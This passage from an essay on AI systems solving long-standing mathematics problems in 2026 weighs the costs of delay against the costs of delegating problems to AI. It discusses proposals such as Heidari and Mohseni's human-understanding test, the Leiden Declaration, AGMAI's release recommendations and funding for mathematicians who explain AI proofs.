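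For a conjecture that nobody needs settled, *g* is close to zero, and even a ten-year delay does almost no harm. A small benefit, such as a good thesis problem for one student, could be reason enough for an AI company to try something else first. The benefit of leaving any single problem open is usually small as well, because the student could work on another. But when a company solves hundreds of problems at once, the alternatives may disappear on the same day, and applying the sum to one problem at a time misses this.

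People also have to guess which conjectures nobody will need. András Juhász points out in Proofs and Prompts that even seemingly abstract mathematics can find applications later. Suppose one conjecture in a thousand eventually leads to a technique that saves 1,000 lives a year. Delaying all thousand answers by three years would lead to 3,000 deaths, an average of three per conjecture, even though nearly all the conjectures were useless. The delay would cause fewer deaths if the technique had to wait for something else anyway. Poincaré's tangle lay mostly unused for decades, so scientists would have lost little by learning of it three years later.

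### Losses that people can make good later

Once people have the answer, they can recover some of what they lost by delegating the problem. Understanding is the clearest example, because they can still study the proof. Number theorists understood the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks of its release.

The by-products of solving a problem can also survive when AI delivers the answer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another area of mathematics. Two of the solutions that OpenAI released in October used it, on problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer learned of these new uses for the trick without working on either problem.

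This kind of recovery is slow. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, and quotes Terence Tao's description of digestion as "subjective and human-paced". AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the third. People also need a reason to digest a proof, and Bessis believes he removed that reason for what he calls his best theorem just by announcing the result. Recovery is impossible if the company doesn't keep the record of an AI's failed attempts, or if nobody is left who can teach a lost skill.

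Researchers can't regain priority once someone else publishes, but universities can restore some of its value to a career. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA). The CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends crediting people for independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI has produced overlapping work. A student who loses a race against an AI system would then still have something to show a hiring committee.

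The hardest loss to repair would be a generation of specialists. Many of the young mathematicians who answered the autumn survey said they had become less likely to stay in the field. Few who leave will come back after five years in another job, and the field also loses the students they would have taught. Slijepcevic (2026), a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, is much more hopeful. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, he describes the present as "creative destruction", in which a new way of creating value replaces an old one, and he believes mathematicians are more needed than ever. He may well be right about their prospects, but young mathematicians could do very well in industry while universities lost the people who would have explained the Riemann proof.

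This loss is also more urgent than the loss of understanding, because someone can still explain a proof in ten years, but a doctoral student may decide this winter whether to apply for academic jobs. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, therefore asks departments to rewrite their job advertisements in the current hiring round, so that applicants know which kinds of work will still count.

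Delay can also cause lasting losses, and the 30,000 deaths are the clearest example. When the losses from delegation can be repaired but those from delay can't, people should take the answer and then repair what delegation damaged. The treatment clearly fits this case. Waiting to settle the conjecture does almost no harm, while a sudden solution may end the project that somebody's career depended on.

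### Heidari and Mohseni's test

Heidari and Mohseni propose a general rule for what to delegate to AI, which they intend to hold even if AI is better than people at research. They imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question, perhaps with a vaccine or a machine-checkable proof, but never gives a reason. They think we should use its answers, but nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle were taken away. They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. This understanding is collective because no one person has to understand everything, as long as the knowledge is spread among people who can question one another. It lasts only if each generation teaches the next to understand, and storing correct results in an archive doesn't do that.

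Their test has two parts. The first, human understanding, allows researchers to hand a task to AI only if their scientific community will still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI's help, and will keep the skills this takes. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The second part would apply even to an AI system that knew exactly what people value. Heidari and Mohseni compare such a system to a program that predicts elections with certainty. Announcing the winner in advance would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and choosing.

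Under this test, researchers can delegate a good deal of their work to AI. In a systematic review, which brings together the published studies on a question, researchers gain most of their understanding from combining the findings, so AI can search for and screen the studies. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people under study is the method, and replacing it with AI would change the research. Researchers can delegate most freely when checking whether their own results reproduce. Until beginners are competent, however, they should work without AI on the parts that build skill, which is consistent with the experiments on students.

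Heidari and Mohseni try to avoid unenforceable rules, since nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or merely accepted the one that an AI system ranked first. They would instead have examiners, hiring committees and reviewers check whether people can answer for their work without AI.

The first part of the test is hard to use. When OpenAI set a model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, nobody could have known whether mathematicians would be able to follow the proof. One unexplained proof also hardly affects what a whole community can do, so each act of delegation could pass the test even if thousands of them together did serious damage. The framework's system for tracking findings deals with this cumulative damage better than the test does.

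### Verified and understood findings

A finding is verified when researchers have checked that it is correct by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. At the beginning of December 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was verified, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was arguably already understood.

If AI verifies findings faster than people can explain them, the gap grows. Suppose AI verifies 1,000 results a year in some field and people manage to explain 200. After five years there are 4,000 unexplained results, and nobody will ever catch up at that rate. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

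- Labelling: when a paper reports a result that AI found, its authors say whether anybody can explain why it is true.
- Dependence: authors who rely on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for work that turns verified findings into understood ones, and institutions give credit for it as research in its own right.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on which questions matter and what results mean for people.

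Number theorists have long followed something like the rule about dependence. Before November, they stated when a theorem assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so readers knew which results would lose their support if the hypothesis turned out to be false. They could now also state when a theorem relies on a proof nobody can explain. The hypothesis would also be near the top of the list of results to explain, because so many others depend on it.

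Labels are fairly easy to check, since colleagues can ask anyone who claims to understand a result to explain it. The framework also lets each field decide how large a gap it will accept. Pure mathematicians and aircraft engineers could sensibly choose very different limits.

If a treatment works in clinical trials, doctors can still use it at once, even if nobody understands it. It would be labelled as verified while other people study why it works. The decision is harder when speed matters so much that people would hand the whole investigation to AI, including the interpretation of the results. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this on an urgent-need track, under four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The people with a stake in the research, or their legitimate representatives, must make the decision democratically. Researchers must disclose that they handed the investigation to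 AI, and the results must get priority for later explanation. Accountable people would still decide which questions to pursue and what the findings mean for human goals.

A treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year would surely qualify as exceptional, but about 830 people it could have saved would die during each month of democratic deliberation, or 5,000 over half a year. Legislatures could avoid most of these deaths by deciding in advance which kinds of emergency qualify.

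### Objections to requiring understanding

Critics can object that more people die when science is slower, and that people who want to understand things should not expect funders to pay for the delay. Heidari and Mohseni have four replies. First, their framework governs which findings scientists may record as understood, not which technologies society may use. Doctors still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. Second, people who use something nobody understands are less able to foresee and correct the consequences. Third, humanity's survival could depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. Fourth, they concede that extreme urgency can justify putting speed first, which is why they propose the urgent-need track.

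The first reply matters most, because it removes the conflict whenever someone has already found and tested a treatment. The point about survival is a good reason to train scientists in general, but it is too remote to justify delaying any particular drug. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that a cost remains, since money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent searching for another.

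Another objection is that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they can't check, so depending on AI is nothing new. The philosopher Ortmann argues that people only need to establish that the AI is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a scientist trusts a colleague, at least one person understands the matter, and others can question that colleague and hold them responsible. If no person understands an AI's result, there is nobody to question. This reply is convincing for the Riemann proof. It would be much weaker for an AI that could explain its results clearly to anyone who asked, because people could then understand those results whenever they needed to.

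Critics also point out that science loses understanding all the time. Heidari and Mohseni reply that specialists usually kept the knowledge that others gave up. They also note that mathematicians accepted the computer proof of the four-color theorem partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases, whereas an AI proof may come with no strategy that any person understands. They claim only that a community should worry if it is steadily becoming less able to explain and challenge what it relies on, not that people must keep every skill.

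They also recognize that their recommendations don't bind the companies that build AI systems. Those companies produced most of the famous solutions of 2026, so a university system would control only part of the problem even if it followed the framework perfectly.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had started writing their own rules before the most famous problems were solved. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden in the Netherlands. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had more than 2,100 signatures within nine days, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* by Harris (2026), who helped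 write the declaration.

IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and try to credit the sources that an AI system drew on. It does not ask for a ban on AI. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether a tool that no company owns would be good enough and, if not, whether protecting the values of mathematics is "worth a delay in obtaining results".

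The recommendations for professional societies include requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs and insisting on peer-reviewed publication. Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. Collaborations between mathematicians and companies should meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

These measures would protect attribution, openness and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions, but they would burden some people more than others. A mathematician who gives up a company's best model will probably publish later than a rival who uses it. Readers can see whether a paper has a disclosure section, but they usually can't tell whether the section is complete. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that individuals and companies can carry out some of the recommendations, such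 as disclosure, while others, such as regulation, need governments. The declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions.

They wrote with the technology of May 2026 in mind, and the first threat they listed was proofs that look convincing but are wrong. By the autumn, correct proofs that nobody could read had become at least as big a problem. They had foreseen this risk and warned that automation might permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field.

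### Releasing answers that companies already have

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems besides Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality.

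AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If a company already has significant results, though, AGMAI wants it to release them as soon as possible.

Heidari and Mohseni, on the other hand, think that releasing results faster than the community can examine them harms understanding. Both concerns are reasonable, but AGMAI has the better policy for results that already exist. A company can leave a problem open by postponing its attempt, but not by postponing the release of a solution. According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. If it had released ten a week, the last would have come out nearly 17 months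 later. Until then, a student could have been writing a thesis on a problem that OpenAI had already solved.

Anyone who wants to slow things down should therefore ask companies to attempt fewer problems, as AGMAI does. This would protect the projects of people already working on those problems but hurt anyone who could use the answers. However, outsiders can't check what a company tries on its own computers, and if one company holds back, a competitor may publish first.

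### Publishing the record of the search

AGMAI also asks companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. They should also explain how they chose the problems and report how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. People could then see some of the detours and failures that a finished proof leaves out.

OpenAI followed part of this advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the number of problems attempted, and estimates of the computing used, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Ten summaries are very few for hundreds of results. AGMAI had recommended a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI put everything in its own and says it is still looking into alternatives.

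The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so most attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. That number is useful, but a student choosing a thesis topic needs to know which problems the model failed to solve. A list of failures would partly address Tao's complaint that nobody can tell which problems are still too hard for AI, though the next model might soon make it out of date. Companies could easily produce the list from logs they already have, but publishing it would reveal their own models' weaknesses to competitors and customers. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

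Formal proofs are much easier to check, and AGMAI asks for them wherever possible. The October release shows why they are needed, since formal material accompanied only about 42% of the main results and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. One had a wrong sign in its argument, and the other two used the same construction.

### Reserving problems for people

Juhász reports that some people want to keep AI away from certain problems, and others want to ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether. Reserving problems would protect the chance to be first to solve them and leave new problems for students, but anyone who could have used the answers would have to do without them. It would also be almost impossible to enforce, because a single company or hobbyist could end the arrangement by publishing a proof, and could find problems to target on a public list of reserved ones. A student who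 registered a thesis problem to protect it would also risk someone else solving it, given Tao's warning about what even a rumour can now set off.

It is easier to set aside some work to do without AI than to reserve a problem for humans. The Harvard report recommends that mathematicians keep ways to contribute that do not depend on AI tools. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze already works this way by choice. He told the declaration's drafters that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, and compared the ideas to children who must grow over the years. A department can offer students the chance to work without AI in a course or an oral examination, where teachers can see how they work. This protects skill and whatever value solving has for its own sake, without denying anyone else an answer.

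### Paying people to explain AI proofs

Funding can reverse some of the recoverable losses. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Each company pledged $5 million, though Anthropic's share includes cash, computing and access to Claude. The foundation manages the grants, which will pay for workshops and conferences, among other things. This arrangement fits AGMAI's view that companies should pay for the work of understanding their results but leave decisions about that work to mathematicians and independent institutions.

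The sum is small for the amount of work. If it were all cash, and a year of a young researcher's time cost $100,000, it would buy 150 years of work, or about two and a half months for each of the 722 manuscripts. The Riemann proof arrived five weeks after the announcement. Not every manuscript deserves that much attention, and most of the money would go to a few of them under the priority rule.

Anyone can check whether the companies have paid and whether a readable explanation has appeared. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company need not make another one the next time it releases a thousand proofs. According to Capucci's (2026) summary of AGMAI's position, companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. With such access, many more people could ask questions about a difficult proof, but they could also produce many more proofs that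 need explaining.

People will also need somewhere to publish explanations. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI results, and record who contributed what. The site depends on volunteers, and few young researchers can spare the time if the work doesn't help them get a job.

Universities can change this without any company's consent. The Harvard report calls it an important contribution to turn an AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics, and recommends that departments consider such work in hiring and promotion. It also recommends moving away from giving most credit to the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce one with little effort. Committees would need more time, because they would have to read explanations and question candidates instead of counting theorems. The report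 also suggests that, for now, departments could let applicants leave research plans out of their applications.
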